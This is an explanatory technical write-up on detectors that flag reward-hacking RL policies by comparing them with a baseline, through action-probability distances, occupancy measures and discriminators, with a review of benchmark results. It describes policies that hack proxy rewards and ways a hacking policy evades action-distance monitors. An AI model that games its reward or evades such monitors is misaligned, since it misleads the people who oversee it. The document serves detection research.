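To compare a new policy with a baseline, a designer has to measure how differently the two behave. Pan and colleagues' Polynomaly detectors do this by calculating the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the same states, without using the proxy reward or the true reward.

### The procedure

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, for 5 rollouts in traffic or 32 in the pandemic simulator.
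2. Select states along the way: every tenth step in traffic, and every step in the pandemic simulator.
3. Give each selected state to both policies and read off their action probabilities. Only the unknown policy acts, so the baseline's probabilities have no effect on the rollout.
4. Compute a distance between the two sets of probabilities in each state.
5. Reduce the distances to one number, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). This number is the anomaly score.
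6. Flag the policy if its score is above a chosen threshold.

The two policies need to be compared in the same state because a sensible policy acts differently in different circumstances. A simulated government should impose more restrictions in a severe outbreak than in a mild one. If the detector only counted how often each policy raised restrictions in its own rollouts, a chance difference in infections could look like a difference between the policies.

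Pan and colleagues sampled every tenth step, presumably because neighbouring states in traffic are usually very similar. This can miss short deviations, since one that lasts only three steps has a 30% chance of including a sampled step. If each of the five rollouts contains one such deviation, at unrelated times, the detector misses all of them about 17% of the time.

### Two distances

A natural starting point is the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure how far a language model had moved during training. For two sets of action probabilities P and Q, it is

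KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of action i. It has two drawbacks for this purpose. Swapping P and Q changes the result, and the result is infinite if P sometimes takes an action that Q never takes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each policy with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Pan and colleagues' other measure compares the square roots of the probabilities:

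H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

They call this the Hellinger distance, but the standard name is the squared Hellinger distance. Both measures are zero when the policies have identical probabilities and reach their maximum when the policies have no action in common. The maximum is 1 for the squared Hellinger distance and about 0.693 nats for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where nats are the units that result from using natural logarithms.

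The pandemic simulator is a convenient example because it has only three actions. Suppose that on a day before hospitals show clear signs of infection, the baseline would probably leave restrictions unchanged and the unknown policy would probably tighten them. These probabilities are invented.

| Action | Baseline | Unknown policy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise restrictions | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
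| Lower restrictions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Keep the current level | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The KL divergence from the average is 0.174 nats for the baseline and 0.142 nats for the unknown policy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of these, about 0.158 nats. For the squared Hellinger distance, raising restrictions contributes 0.210, keeping the current level contributes 0.120 and lowering restrictions contributes nothing. The squared distance is half the sum of these contributions, about 0.165.

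The two results are close. As the policies become more similar, both measures approach the same formula, so the choice between them matters little.

In the traffic simulator, an action is an acceleration, which can take any value in a range, so the sums become integrals. If both policies draw the acceleration from normal distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the squared Hellinger distance is

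H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

Suppose the two policies' mean accelerations differ by 0.5 metres per second squared. The distance is about 0.12 if both standard deviations are 0.5, but about 0.96 if both are 0.1. The distance can also be large when the means are equal. If the baseline's standard deviation is 0.5 and the unknown policy's is 0.1, the distance is 0.38. A policy that has only become more consistent can therefore get a high anomaly score.

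Both formulas measure how easily someone could tell the policies apart by watching their choices, without accounting for the consequences of those choices. Suppose that at every step the baseline takes a disastrous action with probability 0.0001, and the unknown policy takes it with probability 0.01. The squared Hellinger distance is only 0.004. Yet over 200 steps, the chance of taking the action at least once is about 2% for the baseline and 87% for the unknown policy. The mean distance over those steps is 0.004 and the range is zero, so neither summary would draw attention to the problem.

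### Mean and range

Suppose the difference in the pandemic example occurs on 5 days in a rollout of 200, and the two policies agree exactly on the other 195. The mean squared Hellinger distance is 5 × 0.165 / 200, or about 0.004. The range is 0.165, because the largest squared distance is 0.165 and the smallest is zero.

Five days may be enough to do lasting damage, because a new level of restrictions stays in force until another action changes it. With a 60% chance of raising restrictions each day, the unknown policy would raise them three times in five days on average, and it takes only four increases to go from fully open to the strictest stage. If both policies would then keep the current level, they agree every day while the community remains under heavy restrictions, and including those days in the mean makes the policies look more alike.

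The range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest, detects a short, sharp departure but can miss a constant one. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) describes a tiny drone that moves between four locations and is supposed to go clockwise with probability 0.1. A navigation fault raises this probability to 0.9 everywhere. The squared Hellinger distance between the intended and faulty policies is 0.4 in every location, so the mean is 0.4 and the range is zero. Using the largest distance alone would avoid this failure.

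The range also depends on only two of the sampled states. A single unusual state can make it large, and adding states can only increase it or leave it unchanged. A threshold chosen for 5 rollouts may therefore be too low for 32. The mean is steadier because extra rollouts make it more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

Using the squared form of the Hellinger distance affects the mean too. Imagine a different policy that is slightly more inclined than the baseline to raise restrictions every day, with probabilities of 0.15 for raising them, 0.1 for lowering them and 0.75 for keeping them. Its squared distance from the baseline is about 0.003 on every day, so its mean score is lower than that of the policy that departs sharply on five days. With the ordinary Hellinger distance, the order reverses:

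| Policy | Mean squared distance | Mean ordinary distance | Range of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp difference on 5 days of 200 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.165 |
| Slight difference every day | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0 |

Squaring gives rare, large differences relatively more weight. This helps detect reward hacking that depends on a few decisive actions, but a mean of 0.004 is still small enough that ordinary variation between acceptable policies could easily hide it. The benchmark results measure how well these scores separate good policies from bad ones in practice.

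### Running the unknown policy

The detector needs data from the states that the unknown policy reaches, so someone has to run a policy that may be dangerous. This is harmless in a simulator, but a city without a realistic one would need a contained trial, such as on a closed test road, before it could compute the score. A simulator also has to reproduce whatever feature of the world the policy exploits. If the policy has learned to exploit a faulty road sensor, and the simulated sensors all work, the hack may never appear.

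A safer method would run the baseline and compare its actions with those the unknown policy would have taken in the same states. This could reveal some hacks. For example, if the baseline merges onto the highway and the unknown policy would stop as it approaches the merge, the disagreement shows up before either car has stopped. But this method checks only the states that the baseline reaches. A policy could agree with the baseline in those states and behave very differently after a rare event or a chain of small differences had led it to new ones.

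### Consulting the baseline in unfamiliar states

Running the unknown policy creates the opposite problem, because the detector may use the baseline in situations where people never approved it. The baseline network still produces probabilities there, but nobody has checked whether they are sensible.

Comparing the policies' actions can cause errors in both directions. If the baseline network outputs almost no acceleration for a car that has been stationary for a long time, its action matches that of the policy that stopped the car, and the distance between them is small in the states where the failure is most obvious. If the baseline's actions are erratic in an unfamiliar but harmless situation, the distance is large even though the unknown policy's actions are fine. A large distance shows that the two policies differ, but someone has to inspect the states to find out which one is behaving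 abnormally.

### Reading the action probabilities

Pan and colleagues' policies are networks whose action probabilities an experimenter can read directly. Other controllers may output only the action they choose. If a simulator can be reset to the same state, an experimenter can estimate the probabilities by sampling actions repeatedly, but this takes many samples. For an action with a true probability of 0.6, 100 samples give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05. On a real road, the same state never occurs twice, so the experimenter can observe only one action per state.

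The two policies also have to use the same set of actions, and each has to receive the information it normally relies on. A baseline for the glucose simulator, for instance, would need the recent history of the unknown policy's rollout as well as the current glucose level. A fixed formula such as the human-driver model needs further adaptation. It always picks one exact acceleration, so it would be at the maximum distance from a policy that picked a barely different one. Training a network to imitate the formula, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, can supply probabilities, but the distance then depends partly on how random the network's choices are.

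When nobody can read the probabilities, a changed policy may still be detectable from its effects. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson do this for the drone by tracking a single running total, the energy used since the last charge. They learn the distribution of this total at each location under the intended policy. During operation, they compare the current total with that distribution and report a high probability of an anomaly if totals near the observed one are unlikely. The method needs very little memory because the drone doesn't have to store its past actions. In their test, the drone flew for 10,000 steps without a fault and another 10,000 with one, and the reported probability rose when the fault began.

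However, the running total can't show what has gone wrong. It also raised the alarm when the drone kept its intended policy but a faulty engine used an extra 2% of the battery on about half the steps. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson call this a reward anomaly, as opposed to a policy anomaly. Comparing action probabilities distinguishes the two, because the engine fault leaves the probabilities unchanged. The running total was also noisy in a harder robot-arm task, where they warn that false alarms are more likely. They present the work as a proof of concept and say that simple heuristics outperform their method in the tasks they tried.

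### Detecting unusual observations

Most anomaly detection for reinforcement learning is designed to detect changes in the inputs to a policy, perhaps caused by a failed sensor, rather than differences between two policies. It assumes that the policy already works and stays fixed.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) run a trained Atari policy and record the numbers in the layer just before the one that chooses the action, which summarize how the network represents the screen. For each action, they compute the average of these numbers and how the numbers vary together. The detector scores a new screen by its distance from the nearest average, using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the usual variation. It flags the screen if the score is above a statistical threshold. They test the detector on screens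 with random noise, screens from other games, and screens altered to make the policy choose its least likely action.

This detector learns what is normal from the policy it monitors. That is reasonable when the policy is trusted and the camera is unreliable, but it would be a poor way to look for reward hacking. A detector fitted to a policy that always stops the car on the ramp would classify a stationary car there as normal.

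More recent work examines whole sequences of states and actions. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft, then kept it fixed. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal rollouts and tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 rollouts for each. Each fault began a third of the way through the maximum rollout length. They measured performance by AUROC, here the probability that a detector scores a random step after the fault higher than a random step from a normal rollout, so guessing gives 50%.

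| Fault | Effect | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | 99.9% |
| Stuck actuator | The craft repeats one engine action, whatever the policy chooses | 91.9% |
| Gradual drift | The craft's movements become larger over 200 steps | 86.9% |
| Delayed readings | The recorded state lags behind the real one | 69.7% |
| Action-dependent fault | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | 63.6% |

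These figures somewhat overstate practical performance because they use the best detector for each fault, which an operator would not know in advance. The best detector overall averaged 87.4% across the nine faults. It uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and gives a high score when even the closest prediction is wrong. Detectors that look at each state separately cannot recognize a delay, because each delayed reading is an ordinary state that has arrived late.

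One detector also appeared much better than it was at detecting faults that began partway through a rollout, because it separated early steps from late ones even when there was no fault. When Mittag and colleagues compared faulty steps only with normal steps from the same point in a rollout, its average AUROC was 53.9%, where 50% is chance level. An action-distance score could have a similar flaw if two policies' actions tend to differ more late in a rollout and some policies have longer rollouts than others.

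The stuck actuator shows most clearly how the two approaches differ. The policy still chooses sensible actions, but the craft does not carry them out. A Polynomaly detector given this policy and an identical baseline would return a score of zero, because their action probabilities match in every state. A detector that examines the resulting states can detect the craft's unusual motion. Conversely, a comparison of probabilities can detect a new policy that makes different choices without reaching unusual states, while a check on individual states may miss it.

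Someone could also adapt an observation detector to check new policies by fitting it to the baseline's rollouts and running it on the unknown policy's. A car that stands on the ramp for ten minutes would then look unusual even if the baseline would also stay still at that moment. The stuck-actuator result gives some reason to expect this to work, since repeating one action led the craft into recognizably strange states. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that anomaly detection based on simple states or visit frequencies is insufficient for modern language models. For control tasks, a more systematic version compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the shares of discounted time they spend in each state or state-action pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that this works better than comparing action distributions for preventing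 reward hacking during training.

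## Comparing the situations two policies reach

Two policies can choose almost the same actions in every state and end up in very different situations, because small differences add up over many steps. A detector can account for this by comparing how often each policy is in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for this approach in *Correlated Proxies*. The paper's first version, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, has the simplest example.

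### A two-state example

The policy starts in the first of two states, where it receives no reward. A useful action moves it to the second state, where it stays permanently and receives a reward of 1 at every step. Any other action leaves it in the first state.

Suppose the policy takes the useful action with probability p. It is still in the first state at step t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so its share of discounted time there is (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)). If the step that makes the move earns nothing, the return is the remaining share of the time:

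J = γp / (1 − γ + γp)

With γ at 0.99, this is 0.99p / (0.01 + 0.99p).

The first state could be a highway ramp and the second the highway. A driver with p = 0.1 merges after 10 steps on average, and one with p = 0.001 after 1,000. At any single step on the ramp, both will probably wait. In the table, the baseline is the driver with p = 0.1.

| Chance of the useful action | Return | Squared Hellinger distance from baseline in the first state | Summed difference in time spent in each state |
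|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (baseline) | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Lowering p to 0.001 reduces the return by nine-tenths, but the action distance is only 0.04 on a scale that goes up to 1. Raising p to 0.9 improves the return and produces an action distance almost ten times as large. A detector that used the range of action distances would therefore give the better policy the higher anomaly score.

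The mean distance over a rollout does better here. The driver with p = 0.9 soon leaves the only state where it differs from the baseline, so its discounted mean distance is about 0.004, compared with 0.04 for the driver who hardly ever merges. But this depends on the two policies acting identically on the highway. If the better driver also had a harmless habit there, such as keeping to a different lane, its mean distance could easily be the larger of the two.

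### A small action distance can hide a large loss

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this example into a general result, Proposition 3.1 of the first version. It measures action distance by the KL divergence of the policy's action probabilities from the baseline's, averaged over discounted time in the policy's own rollouts. Choose two positive numbers c₁ and δ, as small as you like, and a number c₂, as large as you like. There is then an environment, with rewards between 0 and 1, and a baseline policy for which both of these statements are true:

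1. Some policy is within distance c₁ of the baseline, but its true return is lower by at least 1 − δ.
2. Every policy with the highest possible true return is at least c₂ away from the baseline.

Returns in this environment lie between 0 and 1, so a loss of 1 − δ is nearly everything there is to lose.

The proof adds a choice to the second state between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1 − δ/2. The baseline nearly always takes the slightly worse action. The best policy always takes the better one, so it differs from the baseline at almost every step for a tiny gain. The harmful policy never leaves the first state. Since the baseline leaves that state with only a small probability p at each step, the harmful policy's distance from the baseline is log(1/(1 − p)).

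For example, if c₁ is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and c₂ is 10, then γ is about 0.9995. The baseline takes the useful action on about 1% of its steps in the first state and has a return of about 0.905. The harmful policy is 0.01 nats from the baseline and has a return of zero, while the best policy is 10 nats away and has a return of 1. Any threshold low enough to flag the harmful policy would also flag the best one.

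In the proof, the distance is fixed first and the environment is then chosen to suit it, with γ closer to 1 for smaller distances. The proposition therefore rules out a threshold that is safe in every environment, but not a useful threshold for one particular road or patient. Changing the formula for the distance does not solve the problem, because *Correlated Proxies* proves a related result for almost any divergence between action distributions.

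### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time it spends in each state-action pair:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[ I₀ + γ I₁ + γ² I₂ + … ]

Here Iₜ is 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Summing the shares over all actions in a state gives the state occupancy, the measure in the last column of the table above.

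The occupancy measure equals the state occupancy multiplied by the probability that the policy takes the action in that state. It therefore reflects both how often a policy reaches a state and what it does there.

A policy's return is the average reward over its occupancy measure:

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

This follows from the definition of return by grouping the steps by state-action pair instead of by time. It leads directly to a limit on how much two returns can differ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

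|J(π_base, R) − J(π, R)| = |Σ (μ_base(s, a) − μ_π(s, a)) R(s, a)| ≤ Σ |μ_base(s, a) − μ_π(s, a)|

The inequality holds because multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 cannot make it larger. This is Proposition 3.2 of the first version.

The true limit on the loss of return is half the summed difference. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the pairs on which the baseline spends more time account for half of that difference. The loss is largest when those pairs all earn 1 and the others earn nothing, as in the two-state example. There, the summed difference between the baseline and the driver with p at 0.001 is 1.64, and the loss of return is 0.82.

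A designer can calculate the right-hand side without knowing the true reward, because it contains no reward term. If the summed difference is 0.1, the new policy can be at most 0.05 worse than the baseline under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. A large difference does not rule out a much worse policy, but it does not prove harm either, since a policy that improves on the baseline must also spend its time differently.

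The bound applies to rewards that span a range of 1. If they span a range of B, it grows by a factor of B. For example, a crash might carry a penalty 10,000 times as large as that for an ordinary delay. A policy that spends an extra 0.01% of its time crashing could then lose a lot of reward while barely changing the summed difference.

Occupancy also matters because the evidence for the proxy comes from the situations the baseline visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy over the baseline's occupancy measure. The correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be for state-action pairs the baseline never visits.

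### Why action distances give a weaker guarantee

A small action distance also limits the loss of return if the discount factor γ is fixed, but the limit is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). This factor is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, and it is 100 when γ is 0.99.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derived the factor for policies that imitate an expert. They measured the KL divergence between the expert's and the imitator's actions, averaged over the states the expert visits. If this is at most ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the imitator's total discounted reward falls short of the expert's by at most

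2√2 × √ε / (1 − γ)²

If the imitator matches the expert's occupancy measure to within ε, its return falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times √ε / (1 − γ). Xu and colleagues define return without the factor (1 − γ) used above. Including that factor removes one power of 1/(1 − γ) from each bound, leaving one in the bound for actions and none in the bound for occupancy.

When γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the rescaled action bound is 28, which is useless because returns in this setting can't differ by more than 2. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the action divergence would have to be no more than about 0.000000125 nats. A KL divergence of 0.005 nats between the occupancy measures would guarantee the same, because the summed difference between them is never more than the square root of twice their KL divergence.

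The factor arises because one departure from the baseline can affect every later step. Suppose a policy leaves the baseline's usual path with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns. By the formula from the two-state example, it spends 9% of its discounted time off the path when γ is 0.99, 50% when γ is 0.999 and 91% when γ is 0.9999. The distance between occupancy measures already includes this accumulation, so a bound based on that distance doesn't have to allow for the worst case.

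Xu and colleagues give a three-state example in which the loss grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so nobody can improve the action bound by more than a constant factor. The policy in this example can never leave two of the three states. In many real tasks, it is easier to recover from small errors. A driver who drifts slightly towards the edge of the lane usually steers back, so small differences in steering may have little effect on where the car goes. If γ is zero, only the first decision counts, and *Correlated Proxies* proves that the two kinds of comparison are then equivalent.

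### The tomato garden

The toy world with the watering robot shows how the two comparisons can rank policies in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a hack that would be fairly difficult to find, so they put the sprinkler that earns the robot undeserved proxy reward at the end of one narrow hallway and one of the tomatoes at the end of another.

In the first version of the paper, the policy that hacks the proxy is closer to the baseline than a desirable policy is when measured by actions, but farther from it when measured by occupancy. A simplified garden example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The robot can water, wander or go to the sprinkler, and at the sprinkler it can stay or go back.

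| | Baseline | Good policy | Hacking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of watering, when in the garden | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Chance of wandering, when in the garden | 0.29 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Chance of going to the sprinkler, when in the garden | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance of going back, when at the sprinkler | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Share of time at the sprinkler | 5% | 5% | 83% |
| Share of time spent watering | 67% | 94% | 11% |
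| Mean squared Hellinger distance from baseline | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Summed difference in occupancy from baseline | 0 | 0.55 | 1.57 |

The shares of time are long-run averages, which correspond to a discount factor very close to 1. The share of time at the sprinkler is the chance of going there divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of going back. For the hacking policy, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 83%.

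In the garden, the good policy waters when the baseline would often wander, so it differs from the baseline at nearly every step and has a high action distance. The hacking policy goes to the sprinkler slightly more often than the baseline and is slower to leave. Each change is small in any single state, but together they keep the robot under the sprinkler for most of the day.

Every action-distance threshold that catches the hacking policy also flags the good one, while any occupancy threshold between 0.55 and 1.57 separates them. These numbers are invented, and others could rank the policies differently. For example, a hacking policy that ran straight to the sprinkler and never left would be far from this baseline on both measures.

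### Insulin doses and glucose levels

*Correlated Proxies* illustrates the same effect in the glucose simulator. Because the proxy rewards savings on insulin, the trained policy is more likely than the baseline to give slightly smaller doses. The two policies' action probabilities look similar when plotted together, but their glucose levels look different because the trained policy keeps the patient's typical level far outside the healthy range.

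The policy chooses an insulin dose 288 times a day, so even a small bias towards lower doses can add up. A doctor who compared only the doses would have to work out how the shortfall affects the patient over several hours. A comparison of occupancy measures includes the resulting high glucose levels. This also makes a flagged policy easier to check, since a doctor can recognize a dangerous glucose level without knowing which reward the designers used.

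The plot shows one pair of policies that Laidlaw and colleagues chose to make the point, so it can't show how reliably either comparison detects reward hacking.

### Estimating the distance with a discriminator

In the tomato garden, a program can count how often each policy visits each square. Counting doesn't work in traffic because the exact positions and speeds of the cars almost never recur. *Correlated Proxies* instead trains a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' data apart. The technique comes from imitation learning.

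1. Run both policies in the environment and record the state-action pairs from each.
2. Train the discriminator to give high outputs for the unknown policy's pairs and low outputs for the baseline's.
3. Average the discriminator's output over the unknown policy's pairs. If the discriminator is accurate, this average is the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures.

Training minimizes the following loss, where d(s, a) is the discriminator's output:

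E_π[ log(1 + e^(−d(s, a))) ] + E_base[ log(1 + e^(d(s, a))) ]

The first average is over the unknown policy's occupancy measure, and the second is over the baseline's. The first term is large when the discriminator gives a low output to one of the unknown policy's pairs, and the second is large when it gives a high output to one of the baseline's pairs.

To see why the best output is the logarithm of the ratio of the two occupancies, take a single state-action pair. Let u be the unknown policy's share of time in that pair and b the baseline's. The pair contributes u log(1 + e^(−d)) + b log(1 + e^d) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

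u / (1 + e^d) = b e^d / (1 + e^d)

so e^d = u/b, and d = log(u/b). For example, if the unknown policy spends 6% of its time in a pair and the baseline spends 2%, the best output is log 3, or about 1.1. Xu and colleagues write the same optimum as a probability, u/(u + b), which is 75% here. If the data contain equal numbers of pairs from each policy, this is the chance that such a pair came from the unknown one.

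Unlike the comparison of action probabilities, this method needs rollouts of both the baseline and the unknown policy. But it doesn't need either policy's action probabilities, and the baseline doesn't have to be a network. Recordings of human drivers could serve as the baseline, provided they contain the same measurements as the unknown policy's data. A discriminator that uses only states can also compare policies with different sets of actions.

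The discriminator in *Correlated Proxies* has two layers of 256 units in all four control environments and did not need separate tuning for each. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that its outputs matched the exact log ratios well. However, the policy in that test was trained with a penalty for differing from the baseline in occupancy. Its data probably overlapped more with the baseline's than if it had been trained on the proxy without that penalty, which makes the test easier than the task a detector faces.

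The estimate is least reliable in states that only one of the policies visits. If the unknown policy reaches a state that the baseline never visits, the true log ratio is infinite. The discriminator can then keep reducing its loss by raising its output, so the final estimate depends on when training stops. This is not very serious for a detector, because the score should be very high in such a state, even if its exact value means little.

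Some remedies for unstable estimates would do more harm in a detector. Laidlaw and colleagues limited the size of the discriminator's term in the reward to keep values stable during training. They also discarded the highest and lowest 1% of values when averaging the ratio of the two occupancies. A detector that discarded these values could miss a hack that takes up less than 1% of the policy's time, since those steps would probably have the highest ratios.

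Xu and colleagues point out that a discriminator with limited capacity may never reach the best output, so it measures a distance other than the intended one and can miss real differences. A very flexible discriminator needs more data, because it can learn accidental features of the sampled rollouts. For outputs between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, one term in their error bound depends only on the number of samples. It is about 0.23 with 10,000 independent state-action pairs and 0.07 with 100,000, on a distance that can be at most 2. Neighbouring steps of a rollout are far from independent, so a real detector would need more data to reach the same values.

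Liu and colleagues also conclude that accurate estimates of occupancy are crucial for robustness to reward hacking. A designer can roughly gauge the error by training the discriminator on two separate batches of baseline rollouts and testing it on rollouts it has not seen. The true distance here is zero, so a score well above zero indicates too little data or a discriminator that has memorized its examples.

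## How accurately the detectors flag misbehaving policies

A distance between policies can detect misbehavior only if misbehaving policies are usually farther from the baseline than acceptable ones. Two experiments have measured how often this is true. Pan and colleagues tested action distances on their Polynomaly benchmark, and the results ranged from good to slightly worse than chance. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both action distances and occupancy distances on their own set of policies, and both did much better than action distances had on Polynomaly.

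### The Polynomaly policies

Polynomaly consists of five tasks, each with its own baseline policy.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Policies | Problematic | Acceptable | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Misweighting | 10 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Merge | Speed monitored only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 7 | 63 |
| Merge | Speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 | 16 | 112 |
| Bottleneck | Misweighting | 12 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
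| Pandemic | Political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| All five | | 74 | 38 | 36 | 265 |

The last column gives the number of possible pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy from the same task.

A single researcher assigned all the labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. In traffic, the estimate of true reward averages only five rollouts, so chance could have determined how a borderline policy was labeled, although leaving out the ambiguous policies reduces this risk.

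A "problematic" label does not always mean that a larger network found a hack. The two misweighting tasks appear to use the acceleration and lane-change proxies from Pan and colleagues' main experiments. Larger networks did not lower the true reward on the acceleration proxy, yet most of the policies in both tasks are labelled problematic. This is possible because the labels are relative to the other policies in the task. A policy can do much worse than the others because its training went badly, and flagging it still counts as a correct detection.

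The detectors also have much less data in traffic than in the pandemic simulator. The sampling described earlier gives them about 135 states per policy in traffic, where rollouts last 270 steps, and 6,400 in the pandemic simulator, where rollouts last 200 steps.

### Results of the three detectors

Pan and colleagues report results for the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean squared Hellinger distance and the range of the squared Hellinger distance. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one from the same task.

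| Task and fault | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed monitored only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The range has the highest average over the five tasks, at 73.4%, compared with 71.9% for the mean Hellinger distance and 68.5% for the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence. But the range does little better than guessing when the proxy measures speed only near the merge.

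The traffic results are weakest on the best-known example, in which the car stops on the ramp to raise average speed. A person watching the simulation would notice this at once, but the two mean distances barely beat chance at detecting it. There are two possible reasons, though neither has direct evidence. The baseline for this task is a single layer of four units, and larger networks that merge properly may still accelerate a little differently from it at every step, which raises their mean distance. The policies that hack may also score low because the baseline, too, would stay nearly still once the car has stopped.

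In the pandemic task, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks acceptable policies above problematic ones slightly more often than the reverse, while the range of the divergence ranks 88.1% of the pairs correctly. This would make sense if the problematic policies differ from the baseline mainly on a few decisive days, which affect the range much more than the mean.

The two means give identical results on three tasks, as expected from their similar formulas, but they order six of the 42 pairs differently on the pandemic task.

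Pan and colleagues observe that different detectors do better on different tasks, and infer that future detectors could outperform all of theirs. Choosing the best of the three for each task would give an average of 80.8%. But a designer would need labelled policies to make that choice, and with those labels would have much less need for a detector.

### What 74 policies can show

These percentages are less precise than they look. In the misweighted merge task, 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of the 21 pairs correctly. The range detector's 76.2% means it ordered 16 correctly, one pair fewer. Each of the three acceptable policies belongs to seven pairs, so relabelling or replacing one policy could change the result substantially.

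The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the uncertainty. With A as the AUROC, P as the number of problematic policies and N as the number of acceptable ones, the standard error is the square root of

[ A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (PN)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random problematic policies both score higher than one acceptable policy, and Q₂ the chance that one problematic policy scores higher than two acceptable ones. These terms are needed because pairs that share a policy are not independent.

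For the misweighted merge, A is 0.81, P is 7 and N is 3, which gives a standard error of about 0.14. A 95% interval would run from about 53% to more than 100%. The impossible upper end is a sign that the approximation is strained with so few policies. For the other results in the table, the standard error is between 0.10 and 0.17. (Pan and colleagues do not report standard errors; these follow from their published counts.)

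Counting orderings avoids the approximation. Three acceptable policies can occupy 10 ranks in 120 ways, and 11 of these put at least 17 of the 21 pairs (81.0%) in the right order. A detector that assigned scores at random would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The range detector's result on the pandemic task is harder to attribute to luck, since only 19 of 1,716 orderings (about 1.1%) are as good. But the table contains 15 results, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one this good by luck alone would be about 15%.

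The benchmark therefore supports the claim that action distances carry some information about misbehaviour. It can't be used to rank the three detectors, and it provides little evidence of how any of them would perform on a new task.

### Flagging every policy

AUROC measures how well a detector orders policies, but a designer also needs a threshold. Pan and colleagues' other measure, max F-1, evaluates the flags at the best possible threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. F-1 is their harmonic mean:

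F-1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of problematic policies flagged, FP the number of acceptable policies flagged, and FN the number of problematic policies missed. Max F-1 is the highest F-1 score over all thresholds, so the threshold is chosen knowing which policies are problematic.

A rule that flags every policy is a useful comparison. It catches all P misbehaving policies and wrongly flags all N acceptable ones, so its F-1 is 2P/(2P + N). The last column below gives this score for the benchmark's counts and does not come from Pan and colleagues.

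| Task and fault | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger | Flag every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, speed monitored only near the merge | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.923 | 0.632 |

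Max F-1 cannot be lower than the value in the last column, because a low enough threshold flags everything. All three reported scores equal that minimum on the misweighted merge, and the range detector's scores also equal it on two other tasks. A designer could match those two scores, 0.824 and 0.857, by flagging everything without running a detector.

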